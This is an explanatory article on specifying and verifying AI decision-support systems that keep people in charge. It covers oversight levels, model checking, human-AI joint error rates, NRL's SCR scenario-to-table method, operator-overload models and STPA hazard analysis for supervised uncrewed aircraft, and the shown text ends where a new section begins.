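# High-assurance decision systems that keep people in charge: how AI decision support is specified and verified

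## What is a human-centric decision system, and what does high assurance mean?

A decision support system is software that informs, recommends or prepares a decision that a person makes or can overrule. Many now include machine-learning components, which get their behaviour from training data instead of written rules and make mistakes that no programmer put there. Part of the person's job is to catch those mistakes, so safety depends on the software and also on what the person notices, how much time they have and whether they act. Engineers have much better methods for checking software alone than for checking software and a person together.

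Heitmeyer, Pickett, Breslow and colleagues at the US Naval Research Laboratory used "human-centric" in *High Assurance Human-Centric Decision Systems* (2013) to describe decision support systems that need substantial human oversight and control. Such systems often provide critical services, so developers need strong grounds for believing that the systems meet their requirements. In 2013, no one knew how to get those grounds, because research on software agents, human cognition and mathematical proof had each produced its own models and it was unclear how to combine them. The group set out a process for combining them, which it developed further in *Building High Assurance Human-Centric Decision Systems* (2015).

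Their running example is an operator who controls several uncrewed aircraft at once. The software tracks every aircraft and can warn of danger, but the operator can attend to only a few things at a time. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe a medical case in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. A tool analyses CT scans of the head, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding, and a radiologist or emergency clinician interprets the images and decides on treatment. In aviation, *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* covers an assistant for situations such as an unreliable sensor, when the pilot has to decide whether to keep trusting an instrument.

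### Advising, asking and acting

The usual phrase for people in all these roles, "human in the loop", hides the differences between their jobs. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, point out that in robotics the loop is a real circuit in which readings flow from sensors to a controller, commands flow back to actuators, and a person can sit on that path. They argue that a decision system has no such return path, so the metaphor conveys little about what the person can see or change. This criticism fits the brain scan better than the aircraft, where the operator's commands do travel back. They also suggest finding out whether the machine acts unless somebody stops it or waits for an instruction to act, which applies to both cases.

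When a system only gives advice, a person makes the decision and carries it out. The clinician is in this position because the scan-reading tool cannot treat anyone. When a person approves each action, the system prepares the action and could execute it, but waits for consent. When a person supervises, the system acts and the person intervenes if something looks wrong. Engineers often call this last arrangement "human on the loop".

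The difference matters most when the person is too busy to respond. A system that only advises or needs approval then takes no action, while a supervised system goes ahead. Either default can be unsafe, because an aircraft may reach the danger while waiting for consent to turn, or may turn the wrong way if it acts by itself.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) drew similar lines in a concept paper of March 2024, which proposed three levels. At Level 1, the user takes every decision and implements every action. At Level 2, the system can select and carry out actions, while the user keeps full oversight and can override it at any time. Approval and supervision both fit this level. At Level 3, the system has full authority, with remote monitoring or no user involvement. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) added a Level 0 for automated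 information gathering with no link to a decision. EASA also warns in that paper that operators may trust outputs too much or too little, and that placing a human in the loop is not enough.

Gaube and colleagues' proposed definition of oversight requires one or more people to monitor the system's operation and output, and to intervene when action is needed to reduce a risk. To intervene, they need enough understanding to recognise when action is needed and enough control to take it. An override button is therefore not enough if the supervisor can't tell good outputs from bad.

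### From what people want to what the software does

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system meets its requirements. *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) explains this idea by distinguishing requirements, assumptions and specifications. Requirements describe the effect the system should have on the world, but not how it should achieve it. Assumptions record the relevant facts about the world. A specification states precisely what the system itself must and must not do.

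In the uncrewed aircraft example, with invented numbers, the requirement is that no aircraft enters a marked hazard area. The specification is that the software raises an alert at least 30 seconds before an aircraft would cross the boundary. The assumptions connecting the two are that the operator answers an alert within 20 seconds and that the aircraft can then turn away within 10. Under those assumptions, a system that meets its specification also meets the requirement, because the response and the turn together take at most 30 seconds. This calculation doesn't show whether a tired operator with six aircraft will actually answer within 20 seconds.

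Validation addresses that doubt by checking that engineers are building the right system, which for Rushby means that the requirements match what the customer intends and that the assumptions describe the world correctly. Verification means checking that the specification satisfies the requirements, given the assumptions, and that the finished implementation satisfies the specification. An assurance case, or safety case when the claim is about safety, is the structured argument that ties together the evidence for both. Established practice covers verification in much more detail. DO-178C, the guidelines for software in civil aircraft, lists 71 objectives for the most critical programs, and Rushby observes that they deal entirely with verification.

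How much confidence counts as "high" depends on the harm at stake. For failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely, American guidance suggests a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour. For the next most severe category, the figure is one in ten million. This category includes failures that increase the crew's workload or distress so much that they could not be relied on to perform their tasks.

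Nobody can test for a billion hours before a first flight, so part of the confidence has to come from analysis. Rushby gives a simple formula for how the two kinds of evidence combine:

probability of failure on demand = P(fails, if faulty) × (1 − P(free of faults))

According to Rushby, regulators in effect assigned early nuclear protection systems a zero probability of being fault-free, and relied on extensive random testing to show fewer than one failure in 1,000 demands. If they had accepted that analysis made a system 90% likely to be fault-free, tests showing fewer than one failure in 100 demands would have supported the same result. This reduction in testing seems unavailable for the human part of a decision system, because no analysis could make it plausible that a radiologist, for example, never errs. The case for relying on the radiologist therefore has to rest on observed performance.

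### What testing, simulation and proof can show

Field testing runs the real system in real conditions, with real people if the testers include them. It is indispensable, but it can cover only some of the conditions the system may face. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) explains why software is harder to test than a bridge. Physical materials behave continuously, so engineers can draw broad conclusions from a few measurements. Limited testing of software can rarely give compelling evidence about all conditions, because changing one input can send a program down an untested path. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, cite a prediction that an autonomous car would have to drive billions of miles before anyone could be confident of its safety statistics.

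Simulation replaces the world with a model and runs chosen scenarios through it. Engineers can try far more situations this way, including ones too dangerous to stage, but they learn only about the scenarios they ran. Formal verification uses mathematical proof or exhaustive search, and its result covers every behaviour that the model allows. The result doesn't cover anything the model omits, which might include power failures or people misreading a display.

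Model checking is the easiest form of formal verification to follow by hand. A program starts from a model's initial state, explores every state it can reach, and looks for a violation of a stated property. If it finds one, it prints the steps that led there, called a counterexample. Suppose a computer plans a route for an uncrewed aircraft, a screen displays the route, and the aircraft flies it once the operator presses "approve". The computer can revise the route until then, and the screen takes a moment to refresh. This system has four states.

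| State | Meaning | Possible next steps |
|---|---|---|
| Matched (start) | Screen and computer hold the same route | Computer revises the route: go to Mismatched. Operator approves: go to Flying displayed route |
| Mismatched | Computer holds a newer route than the screen | Screen refreshes: go to Matched. Operator approves: go to Flying hidden route |
| Flying displayed route | Aircraft follows the route that was on the screen at approval | None |
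| Flying hidden route | Aircraft follows a route that was not on the screen at approval | None |

The property to check is that the system never reaches "Flying hidden route". From Matched, the search finds Mismatched and "Flying displayed route", both harmless. From Mismatched, it finds Matched, which it has already visited, and then the forbidden state. In this counterexample, the computer revises the route, the operator approves before the screen refreshes, and the aircraft flies a route that nobody has seen. If the refresh takes a fifth of a second, a tester could press the button a thousand times without ever pressing it during that delay.

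The fix is to lock the button while the screen and the computer disagree. This removes one step from the model, and a second search finds only three reachable states, none of them forbidden. The property now holds for every run of the model, however long.

The aircraft can still fly a route that the operator has not read. Suppose the operator reads the first route and reaches for the button. Before they press it, the computer revises the route, the screen refreshes and the button unlocks, so they press it without having read the new route. The repaired model allows this sequence, and the proof is still correct, because the property concerned what was on the screen, not what the operator had read. To expose the problem, the model needs one more variable that records the route the operator last read. With this variable, it includes a very small human model, which is a description of how a person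 perceives, decides or acts that a computer can simulate or check together with the machine.

### Why verifying the AI alone is not enough

Two numbers about the person are enough to change the verdict on a system. Suppose that an AI errs in 5% of cases. The person who reviews its advice corrects half of those errors, but also wrongly overrules 3% of the correct advice. The joint error rate is

0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 0.025 + 0.0285 = 5.35%

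In 10,000 cases, the AI makes 500 errors. The reviewer corrects half of them but wrongly changes 285 of the AI's 9,500 correct answers, which leaves 535 errors. The outcome is slightly worse than without the review, even though the reviewer accepts 97% of the AI's correct answers. Proving that the AI errs in no more than 5% of cases would not change this, because the reviewer introduces the extra errors after the AI has finished.

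The calculation assumes that each case has one right answer, and that a person who overrules a wrong answer always replaces it with the right one. It also assumes that the person reviews every case, and that the two rates are the same for easy and hard cases, early and late in a shift. Finally, it assumes that all errors do equal harm, which is often false in medicine. If an AI error that the reviewer misses did ten times the harm of a wrongful overrule, the total harm with a reviewer would be little more than half of what it would be without one.

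If all errors are equally harmful, the person helps only if they remove more errors than they add. When the AI is wrong 5% of the time and the person catches half of those errors, they break even if they wrongly overrule about 2.6% of the AI's correct outputs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* offers a way to examine what produces such rates.

 The work, which appeared in 2026, treats checking as signal detection, a theory from psychology about telling a signal from noise. An error that the person corrects is a hit, with rate H, and a true statement that the person changes is a false alarm, with rate FA. Sensitivity, the ability to tell the two apart, is

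d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(FA)

where Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. For the reviewer above, d′ is 0 − (−1.88) = 1.88. A separate quantity, the criterion, measures how much evidence of error the person demands before overruling.

Correct advice is 19 times as common as wrong advice here, so if both kinds of mistake do equal harm, the person should overrule the AI only on evidence at least 19 times as likely to come from an error as from a correct answer. A reviewer who catches 50% of the AI's errors and overrules 3% of its correct answers is using a threshold of about 6. With the same sensitivity and the stricter threshold, the reviewer would catch only about 27% of the errors but overrule only about 0.6% of the correct answers, and the joint error rate would fall to about 4.25%. A test that counted only the errors caught would therefore rank the reviewer with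 the stricter threshold lower, even though that reviewer produces better decisions.

Improving the AI does not remove the problem. If its error rate falls to 1% and the reviewer's two rates stay the same, the joint error rate is 3.47%, more than three times that of the AI alone. Real reviewers would probably adjust as they came to trust the system, but they could then develop automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice despite evidence that it is wrong. The goal is complementarity, where person and AI together decide better than either does alone. But Wilson and colleagues cite a review of over a hundred studies, by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which combinations of people and AI did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone.

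Engineers can specify a component's behavior in an assume-guarantee contract, which guarantees certain outputs only while stated assumptions about the component's inputs hold. The contract for the scan-reading tool might guarantee an error rate of 5% on scans from the machines and patient groups in its tests. A claim about diagnoses also needs a contract for the clinician, backed by its own evidence.

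### Machine, environment and person

To support claims about the whole system, a model has to include the machine, its environment and the person. Wang and Pinto rank the machine as the easiest to model, because engineers are designing it. The environment is harder, but knowledge of the field helps. People who fly aircraft, for example, know a good deal about weather, terrain and traffic. The person is the hardest, because the model has to account for behavioural, neurological, psychological and social influences, which are all difficult to formalise.

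Workload, trust, boredom and situational awareness also affect whether an operator catches an error, but researchers can neither define them precisely nor measure them directly. Workload, for example, has no commonly accepted formal definition, and different ways of measuring it often give conflicting results. People perform worse with too little work as well as too much, so an engineer who removes tasks to prevent overload may end up with an inattentive operator. According to Wang and Pinto, safety analysts have traditionally avoided the difficulty by counting the operator only as a safeguard against other hazards and leaving the operator's own failures out of the analysis.

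## How did the Naval Research Laboratory propose to build such systems?

In *Building high assurance human-centric decision systems*, Heitmeyer and colleagues at the Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) wanted developers to plan for the operator's limits from the start while still proving properties of the software. Their process draws on three disciplines. Specialists in formal methods build a mathematical model of the system and check its behaviour. Cognitive scientists contribute a model that predicts when the operator will be overloaded. Researchers on adaptive agents, which are programs that adjust to the user or the situation, contribute a software assistant. The formal model provides the assurance, while the cognitive model and the assistant are meant to improve performance.

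*Modeling and Specifying Requirements for Safety-Critical Systems* (Heitmeyer, 2013) describes two failures of military software that help explain the interest in precise specifications. In one, a Navy drone lost contact with its operators and entered restricted airspace near Washington, although its program should have sent it straight back to the airfield. In the other, a US soldier in Afghanistan entered the coordinates for an air strike into a GPS receiver, saw the low-battery light and changed the battery. The receiver then reset the coordinates to its own position, as it was designed to do after a battery change. The soldier pressed "Fire", and the strike killed the soldier and three comrades.

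Verification can catch faults like the drone's, where the software departed from the plan. But the receiver worked as its designers intended, so catching its fault would have required a written rule that it may send only coordinates the user has confirmed since it last started. To write that rule, somebody would have had to think about what a person will assume after changing a battery.

### From scenarios to tables

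Few software projects have a requirements model precise enough to check. *Obtaining Trust in Autonomous Vehicles* (Heitmeyer and Leonard, 2015) reports that practitioners find formal notations hard to understand and doubt that they scale or are cost-effective. But many practitioners do write scenarios, often as Message Sequence Charts. In these charts, each participant has a vertical line, time runs down the page, and arrows show the messages participants send each other. The NRL group looked for a way to turn such scenarios into a formal model.

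Ordinary charts contain too little information for this. According to Heitmeyer, they have no variables for the system's state and no way to attach a condition to a step, and it is unclear how several charts combine into one system. The group therefore designed its own version, the Event Sequence Chart, and added a Mode Diagram. A mode is a set of states in which the system behaves in broadly the same way. In Heitmeyer's example of a nuclear plant's safety injection system, the three modes correspond to water pressure that is too low, permitted or high. The Mode Diagram shows how the system moves between modes, and numbered labels connect it to the charts. A third component, the Scenario Constraint, lists the variables' starting values, the assumptions about the environment and the properties that must hold.

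People draw the charts and the diagram and connect them. Software then derives two kinds of function:

next mode = F(current mode, event)

new value of an output = G(current mode, event)

Each output has one function of the second kind. Together with the variables and their types, these functions make up the formal model.

The model is written as tables in SCR (Software Cost Reduction), a notation that NRL developed in the late 1970s to document the flight software of the A-7 attack aircraft. SCR describes a system through monitored variables, which the system observes, and controlled variables, which the system sets. The requirements relate the two, and separate constraints describe what physics and the environment allow. An event is a change in a monitored variable. "@T(c) WHEN d" means that condition c has just become true and d was true immediately before. "@F(c)" means that c has just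 become false.

Heitmeyer and Leonard chose tables because developers can readily extend and modify existing ones. Developers have trouble writing tables from scratch, so the synthesis tool does that for them. SCR also came with tools for checking models, simulating them and generating tests and code.

### A small example

The following illustration is not from the NRL papers. An engineer draws three scenarios for one uncrewed aircraft:

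1. The aircraft's path comes to cross a hazard. The system alerts the operator, who changes the course, and the alert stops once the path is clear.
2. The radio link fails, and the aircraft returns to its airfield.
3. The radio link fails while the battery is low, and the aircraft lands at the nearest safe site.

The aircraft starts in Cruising with a working link and a clear path. The scenarios give this table of mode transitions:

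| Current mode | Event | New mode |
|---|---|---|
| Cruising | @T(HazardAhead) | Alerting |
| Cruising | @T(LinkLost) | Returning |
| Cruising | @T(LinkLost) WHEN BatteryLow | Landing |
| Alerting | @F(HazardAhead) | Cruising |

A second table sets the alert, which is on in Alerting and off in the other three modes.

SCR's consistency checker finds the first mistake without needing any information about safety. If the link fails during cruising and the battery is low, the second and third rows both apply and give different answers. The engineer assumed a healthy battery when drawing scenario 2 but didn't state that assumption. Adding "WHEN NOT BatteryLow" to the second row removes the conflict. The checker also looks for missing cases, and would have reported an error if the second table had given no value for the alert in Landing.

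Another mistake appears only when the engineer states a property. Suppose the aircraft must never be in Alerting while the link is down, because it would be waiting for an operator who cannot reach it. In SCR, the mode stays the same if no row applies. A model checker finds a counterexample in which the path comes to cross a hazard, the system enters Alerting, the link fails, and the aircraft stays in Alerting. Each scenario was sensible, but none included both a hazard and a failed link.

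Two more rows fix the model by sending the aircraft from Alerting to Returning or Landing, depending on the battery. The property now holds in every run, because a link failure always takes the aircraft out of Cruising or Alerting and no row leads back to either mode. The property does not cover whether the route home avoids the hazard, which needs a separate check.

Heitmeyer and Leonard accept that a model generated from scenarios is inherently incomplete, and they rely on the consistency checker to find gaps. The checker would have missed the link failure during an alert because staying in the same mode is a valid response, so someone had to think of the property first.

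### What the checks found in real specifications

After two independent teams had inspected the requirements for a Navy aircraft's flight program by hand, the consistency checker found 17 missing cases in 36 function definitions and 57 conflicts among 4,319 logical expressions that defined mode changes. One conflict arose at latitudes between 70 and 80 degrees if the Doppler radar came up before anyone had entered the aircraft's present position. The requirements then allowed the navigation system to switch from inertial mode to either of two other modes. According to Heitmeyer, such checks take seconds to minutes.

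Checking safety properties took more preparation. A contractor's specification for a weapons control panel had more than 250 variables, several of them real numbers, which made it too large for a model checker. The NRL team removed variables that did not affect the properties and simplified the values of others, which left 55. Model checking then showed that the specification violated all six of its safety properties. One property required the panel to prevent a torpedo tube's vent valve from opening unless the pressure difference between the missile and the tube was within safe limits.

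Simplifying a model can create violations that the full system would never produce. The team therefore replayed each counterexample in a simulator to check whether the full system could produce the same violation. The simulator had a realistic copy of the panel's controls, so Navy staff could also use it to judge whether the specified behaviour was what they wanted.

Both results concern models that people translated from existing documents. They are good evidence for SCR's checks, but they don't show whether synthesis from scenarios produces good models. Heitmeyer and Leonard's evidence on that question comes from an uncrewed ground vehicle that disposes of explosives. SCR's simulator advances in discrete steps and cannot show movement, so they connected it to eBotworks, a three-dimensional simulator for such vehicles. The SCR model controlled the vehicle, while eBotworks simulated its movement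 and reported its position and status.

During a simulated mission, the property checks exposed an error in which the vehicle brought the explosives home without unloading them first. The danger was realistic, since Heitmeyer had earlier cited an incident in which a ground vehicle dragged an improvised bomb towards a disposal team. However, simulation gives no assurance about missions that nobody ran.

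### Predicting when the operator is overloaded

The cognitive part of the process starts from fan-out, the largest number of robots that one person can supervise. It depends on interaction time (IT), which is how long a robot needs the operator's attention, and neglect time (NT), which is how long it can then manage alone. In its simplest form,

fan-out = NT / IT + 1

In an invented example, each aircraft needs 10 seconds of attention and can then fly unattended for 40. The operator can serve four others before the first needs help again, so fan-out is five. Later versions of the formula also count the time an aircraft waits because the operator is busy with others or has not noticed it. With 6 seconds of waiting per aircraft, the calculation becomes 40 / (10 + 6) + 1 = 3.5, so the operator can manage only three.

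Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2010), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, measured the limit in a simulated search of a building. Sixteen people each supervised teams of two, four, six and eight robots, with eight minutes to collect 22 objects. They gained a point for each object and lost one for each robot still inside at the end. Scores were highest with four to six robots. People with eight robots could have left two idle and done as well as with six, but only three chose to use fewer.

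Some operators in that study could manage more than six robots, so an average limit is of little use for deciding whether a particular operator needs help at a particular moment. *Dynamic Operator Overload* (Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues, 2014) adapted fan-out to predict this in real time. Its model estimates the probability that an aircraft will be damaged by flying into a hazard area. *Adaptive Automation and Cue Invocation* (Gartenberg, Breslow and colleagues) lists the model's three inputs. The first is neglect time, redefined as the time between the aircraft's path first crossing a hazard and the predicted moment of contact. The other two come from an eye tracker and measure how long the operator took to look at the objects involved and how many times their gaze rested on irrelevant ones. The system alerts the operator when the probability passes a threshold.

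Unlike cognitive architectures, the model does not simulate how a person thinks. Breslow and colleagues report that it still generalised well to variants of the original task. When they used it to trigger alerts, the damage rate was half that without alerts.

That comparison shows that the alerts helped, but not that the system needed an eye tracker or a model of the operator, because a simpler alarm might have helped as much. Gartenberg and colleagues tested parts of this question in two experiments with undergraduates, who received extra course credit. Each student supervised five simulated aircraft on a map with 18 hazard areas, one of which jumped to a new position every four seconds. When an aircraft reached its target, the student had to find an object such as a ship or a car in a photograph. The student couldn't enter commands on the map during this search, but the aircraft kept flying.

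In the first experiment, the model decided when to give an alert. The relevant hazard flashed for one group, and a random hazard flashed for the other. The researchers analysed data from 22 of 29 students, after excluding those with missing or poor eye-tracking data. Students with accurate alerts had 1.86 incidents of damage on average, compared with 3.95 for those with random alerts. They looked at the flashing hazard after 61% of alerts, compared with 25% in the other group. Accuracy matters, but random flashes may distract people, so this comparison does not measure the benefit of accurate alerts over no alerts.

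The second experiment is more informative about the model itself because Gartenberg and colleagues compared it with a simple alarm that flashed as soon as an aircraft's path crossed a hazard, whatever the operator was doing. They analysed data from 45 of the 52 students.

| Average result | Simple alarm | Overload model |
|---|---|---|
| Warning time before possible contact | 40.9 seconds | 26.8 seconds |
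| Incidents of damage | 2.70 | 3.77 |
| Times a student looked at the problem, then turned to another | 12.2 | 5.3 |
| Time between looking at the alert and acting | 7.3 seconds | 5.5 seconds |

Average damage was lower with the simple alarm, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the uncertainty was too large to rank the two approaches or to call them equal. The results therefore do not show that the eye tracker and the model reduced damage more than a basic path calculation did.

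The two kinds of alert led to different mistakes. With the early alarm, students more often saw the problem, decided to deal with something else and failed to return in time. With the model's later alert, they seemed more likely never to look at the problem, although that difference fell just short of statistical significance. Gartenberg and colleagues suggest combining the two, with an early cue to make the operator aware of the hazard and a late one to prompt action. The model also gives no alert when it predicts that the operator will cope. Having fewer interruptions could help over a long shift, a benefit that damage counts may not capture. Testing this would require sessions much longer than the ten minutes used here.

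The researchers also caution that trained operators might postpone fewer problems because they understand the timing better, and that people might act sooner if mistakes had serious consequences.

### Testing the assistant on simulated users

Deciding how much an assistant should do is difficult. Too little help leaves the operator overloaded, but Gartenberg and colleagues cite research linking higher levels of automation to complacency and poorer awareness of the situation. The best level may also differ between operators. To compare many designs on real people, developers would have to recruit participants again after each change.

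The NRL group proposed to use simulated users instead. *High Assurance Human-Centric Decision Systems* introduces a way to synthesize user models from data collected in participant studies, and Pickett, Aha and Trafton (2013) address the same subject in *Acquiring User Models to Test Automated Assistants*. Such a model is generally a rule fitted to records of what people did in each situation. If an operator usually dealt with the aircraft closest to a hazard, the simulated operator will tend to do so too. Engineers can then run the simulated operator with an assistant thousands of times and vary how much the assistant does.

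The 2015 journal paper presents a pilot study of this kind, which looked for the best level of assistance for different users and evaluated the agent's design with synthesised user models. Such a study can rule out poor designs with little effort. But its results are predictions about people, and depend on whether real users would behave as the models do once they have the assistant.

There are reasons to doubt that they would. In the second alert experiment, the timing of a flashing circle changed how students worked. Those with the early alarm put off problems more than twice as often as the other group, so a user model fitted to one group would have predicted the other's behavior poorly. Crandall and colleagues faced a similar difficulty when they computed which robot an operator should attend to next. Their calculation assumed that following a new schedule would not change how long people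 took to switch between robots or what they did with each one. They concluded that, where small changes can make such a model inaccurate, operators should use its predictions as guidance and not be bound by them. An alert that operators can ignore fits that advice, and so would an assistant whose suggestions they can refuse.

User models are still useful for finding failures. If an assistant confuses a plausible simulated operator, its designers have found a possible problem without putting anyone at risk. They still need to test the assistant with people, even if it helps the simulated operator.

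### Where the proof stops

Heitmeyer gives two examples of properties to check in a system for an operator with several uncrewed aircraft. If two aircraft are on a collision course, the system notifies the operator within half a second. If an aircraft has no assigned target, the system notifies the operator within one second. Both properties cover only the notification, and the operator still has to see the message, understand it and act.

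The first alert experiment gives a rough idea of how much can go wrong after that point. When the correct hazard flashed, students looked at the aircraft, its target or the hazard after about 89% of alerts. When they looked, they resolved the problem about 97% of the time. Multiplying these averages gives 86%, so about one correct alert in seven did not lead to a solution. This figure comes from students in one simulation and should not be applied to trained crews, but it shows why a verified notification time is not a substitute for evidence about how people respond.

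Heitmeyer and Leonard distinguish system trust, which is confidence that the system behaves as intended, from operational trust, which is confidence that it helps people do their tasks. Formal verification supports system trust. For operational trust, they call for a well-designed interface and for people to validate that the automation will help, using simulation based on the formal model.

The process brings the three disciplines into one development effort, but they produce different kinds of evidence. The SCR model yields proofs about software, the overload model yields probabilities with error rates, and the user models yield forecasts. Combining a proof about the software with a probability estimated from students does not produce a proof about the team. One way to address this is to include a simplified operator in the model being checked, as later researchers did with a pilot and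 an AI assistant.

Physical movement was another open problem, because SCR represents behaviour in discrete steps whereas a vehicle moves continuously. In 2013, Heitmeyer listed the exchange of models between discrete and continuous tools as an unresolved issue. The link to eBotworks partly addressed this by letting the two kinds of model be simulated together, but it didn't allow proofs that covered both. Heitmeyer and Leonard's plans in 2015 included better tools for writing scenarios and synthesising models, an easier way to connect SCR to other simulators, and work with simulators for another ground vehicle and an uncrewed cargo helicopter.

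Three Lockheed Martin sites had used SCR's tools since 1999, and the company told NRL that it was supporting close to 1,500 models. This work used the older notation and its checks, while the synthesis method was at an earlier stage. Carolyn Gasarch of NRL built a prototype tool for synthesis, and Michael Thomas of the University of Maryland applied it to the ground vehicles.

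## How are requirements written for people and machines that share a decision?

Engineers use hazard analysis to find the properties a model checker will test. They start from the harm they want to avoid and work back to the behaviour that could cause it. Most older methods divide a system into parts, estimate how often each part fails and combine the results. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) object that accidents also happen when every part does what its designers intended.

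Leveson and Thomas give the example of a Navy test in which a pilot aimed at the aircraft ahead and fired a dummy missile. The software could substitute another missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software launched a live missile instead. Apparently nobody involved knew that the software could switch missiles. Leveson and Thomas add that the older probability calculations require failures to be random, which those of people and software are not.

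### From losses to unsafe commands

Their alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a four-step method that treats safety as a control problem. *Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues, 2021) applies it to an operator who supervises several uncrewed aircraft. In the system studied, a program called the fleet controller draws up plans, and the operator approves or denies them.

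Analysts first list the losses that stakeholders will not accept, such as a death, a damaged aircraft or a failed mission. They then list hazards, which are system states that will lead to a loss in a worst-case environment. One hazard is that aircraft violate their separation limits. Reversing a hazard gives a first safety constraint, in this case that aircraft must not violate those limits.

The second step is to draw the control structure. The operator sits above the fleet controller, which sits above the aircraft. Commands run down the diagram and feedback runs up. Each controller has a process model, which is its picture of what it controls and, for a person, is a mental model. The diagram shows who can send a command, but the receiver may not obey it.

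In the third step, analysts look for situations in which each command would be unsafe. A controller can fail to give a necessary command, give one that causes a hazard, give one at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or apply one for too long or too short a time. With the command "approve", the operator could fail to approve a good plan, approve a bad one, or approve a good one so late that it no longer suits the mission. Duration does not apply, because approval is a single event.

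The fourth step is to explain how each unsafe command could occur. Johnson and colleagues give several scenarios for late approval. In one, a plan becomes urgent after it reaches the operator, and nothing on the screen shows the change. In another, the fleet controller revises the plan so often that the operator never finishes reviewing a version. Each scenario leads to a design recommendation or a question the designers must answer. The full analysis produced 130 scenarios, 65 recommendations and 64 questions.

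Those totals show that the method is productive, but not that the list is complete. Leveson and Thomas report that in many comparisons STPA found every scenario that traditional methods found, and more. However, they developed the method, and its fourth step still depends heavily on what analysts can imagine. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and to let reviewers look for gaps.

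### When each controller expects the other to act

Ordinary STPA examines commands one at a time, so it can miss problems between controllers that share a task. *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) outlines an extension, STPA-Teaming, that examines combinations of commands. If two controllers can each give two commands, each of the four commands may be present or absent, which makes 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Three controllers with four commands each would give 2¹², or 4,096, so the researchers wrote an algorithm to manage the growth and automate part of the search. They also consider timing, such as one controller starting an action before another has finished a different one.

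Analysts work through nine dynamics of collaborative control to explain how an unsafe combination could arise. The questions below apply these dynamics to the operator and the fleet controller.

| Dynamic | A question to ask |
|---|---|
| Cognitive alignment | Do both have the same picture of the aircraft and of each other? |
| Lateral coordination | How do controllers at the same level agree on what to do? |
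| Mutually closing control loops | Does safe control need a contribution from each? |
| Shared authority | Can both give the same command? |
| Transfer of authority | When one hands over a task, how does the other confirm receipt? |
| Dynamic authority | Can the commands that each may give change during a mission? |
| Dynamic hierarchy | Can the question of who supervises whom change? |
| Dynamic membership | What happens when an operator or an aircraft joins or leaves? |
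| Dynamic connectivity | What happens when a communication link drops? |

Johnson and colleagues ask who checks that a plan is still appropriate if time passes between approval and execution. Their question shows why combinations matter. Suppose the operator approves a route at noon for a 12:10 launch, and at 12:04 a hazard area moves across the route. Both the operator and the fleet controller can replace an approved route.

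| Operator replaces the route | Fleet controller replaces the route | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The aircraft flies into the hazard area |
| Yes | No | The aircraft avoids the hazard |
| No | Yes | The aircraft avoids the hazard, but on a route that nobody approved |
| Yes | Yes | The aircraft may follow one route while the operator expects the other |

In the first row, the operator has watched the fleet controller revise draft plans all morning whenever a hazard moved, and so assumes that the route is still clear when the controller sends no update. But the controller stops checking a route after the plan is approved, because its designers assumed that changing an approved plan was up to the operator. The operator's inference is reasonable, and the software meets its specification.

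Ordinary STPA would list both omissions, and Leveson and Thomas tell analysts not to dismiss one because a safeguard exists. They also warn that controllers working in parallel may make assumptions about each other's actions. STPA-Teaming puts the two omissions in the same row, which prompts the analyst to look for a common explanation. Three requirements could follow:

1. The fleet controller shall compare each approved route with current hazard data until the aircraft completes it.
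2. If it finds a conflict before launch, it shall hold the aircraft and notify the operator.
3. Only the operator shall approve a replacement route.

These requirements also rule out the third and fourth rows, because the fleet controller can no longer replace an approved route by itself. An aircraft already in flight would need a different rule, since it may not be able to wait.

Kopeikin and colleagues examined 101 interactions from the aerospace literature and found examples of every dynamic. Systems not yet in service tended to have more of these dynamics than systems already flying. The sample does not represent aerospace as a whole, but the difference suggests that designers are moving towards arrangements that ordinary STPA handles least systematically.

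### Who has to monitor whom

Under the new requirements, the fleet controller may hold an aircraft, but the operator is still responsible for the mission. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, call this an authority–responsibility mismatch, in which one agent has the authority to perform an activity and another is responsible for its outcome. The responsible agent can meet that responsibility only by monitoring the other's work, so assigning a task to a machine gives the person a monitoring task. A requirement that assigns a function to software therefore needs a companion requirement that gives the responsible person the information and time to check the software's work.

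Neogi and colleagues describe how Amy Pritchett's group at Penn State simulated this kind of monitoring in a cookie-delivery service. The simulated day had several agents, five electric vehicles and 30 missions, which took 60 flights. One vehicle had a degraded battery and, if nobody detected the fault, would eventually depart without enough energy to finish its flight. The simulation generated monitoring actions wherever one agent had authority and another had responsibility. The researchers measured how often basic, full and extended monitoring each detected the fault and how often each raised a false alarm.

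None of them was perfect. Accuracy varied greatly with how information was spread across the team and when the check took place. It also depended on what the monitor compared the readings with, such as the charge needed for the next flight or the way a healthy battery drains. Monitoring also added to the agents' workload and to the information they had to exchange. When they were busy, they postponed checks until the checks were too late to help.

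Delaying a delivery has immediate consequences, but a missed check usually goes unnoticed when nothing goes wrong. Airlines counter this imbalance with crew resource management, a set of cockpit teamwork practices that explicitly requires monitoring. Neogi and colleagues suggest that new kinds of operation may need an equivalent.

The simulation covered one fault and used simulated agents, so it can't be used to estimate how often real operators would miss a weak battery. But it shows that monitoring can fail for reasons other than boredom or carelessness. A requirement that "the operator shall monitor the battery" would have left out the information, timing and workload on which the result depended. Neogi and colleagues also point out that a 1951 report on air traffic control by Paul Fitts and others found that people are poor *passive* monitors, though it is commonly read as saying that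 they monitor badly in general. A better-designed task may therefore improve their performance.

### From a sentence to a formula

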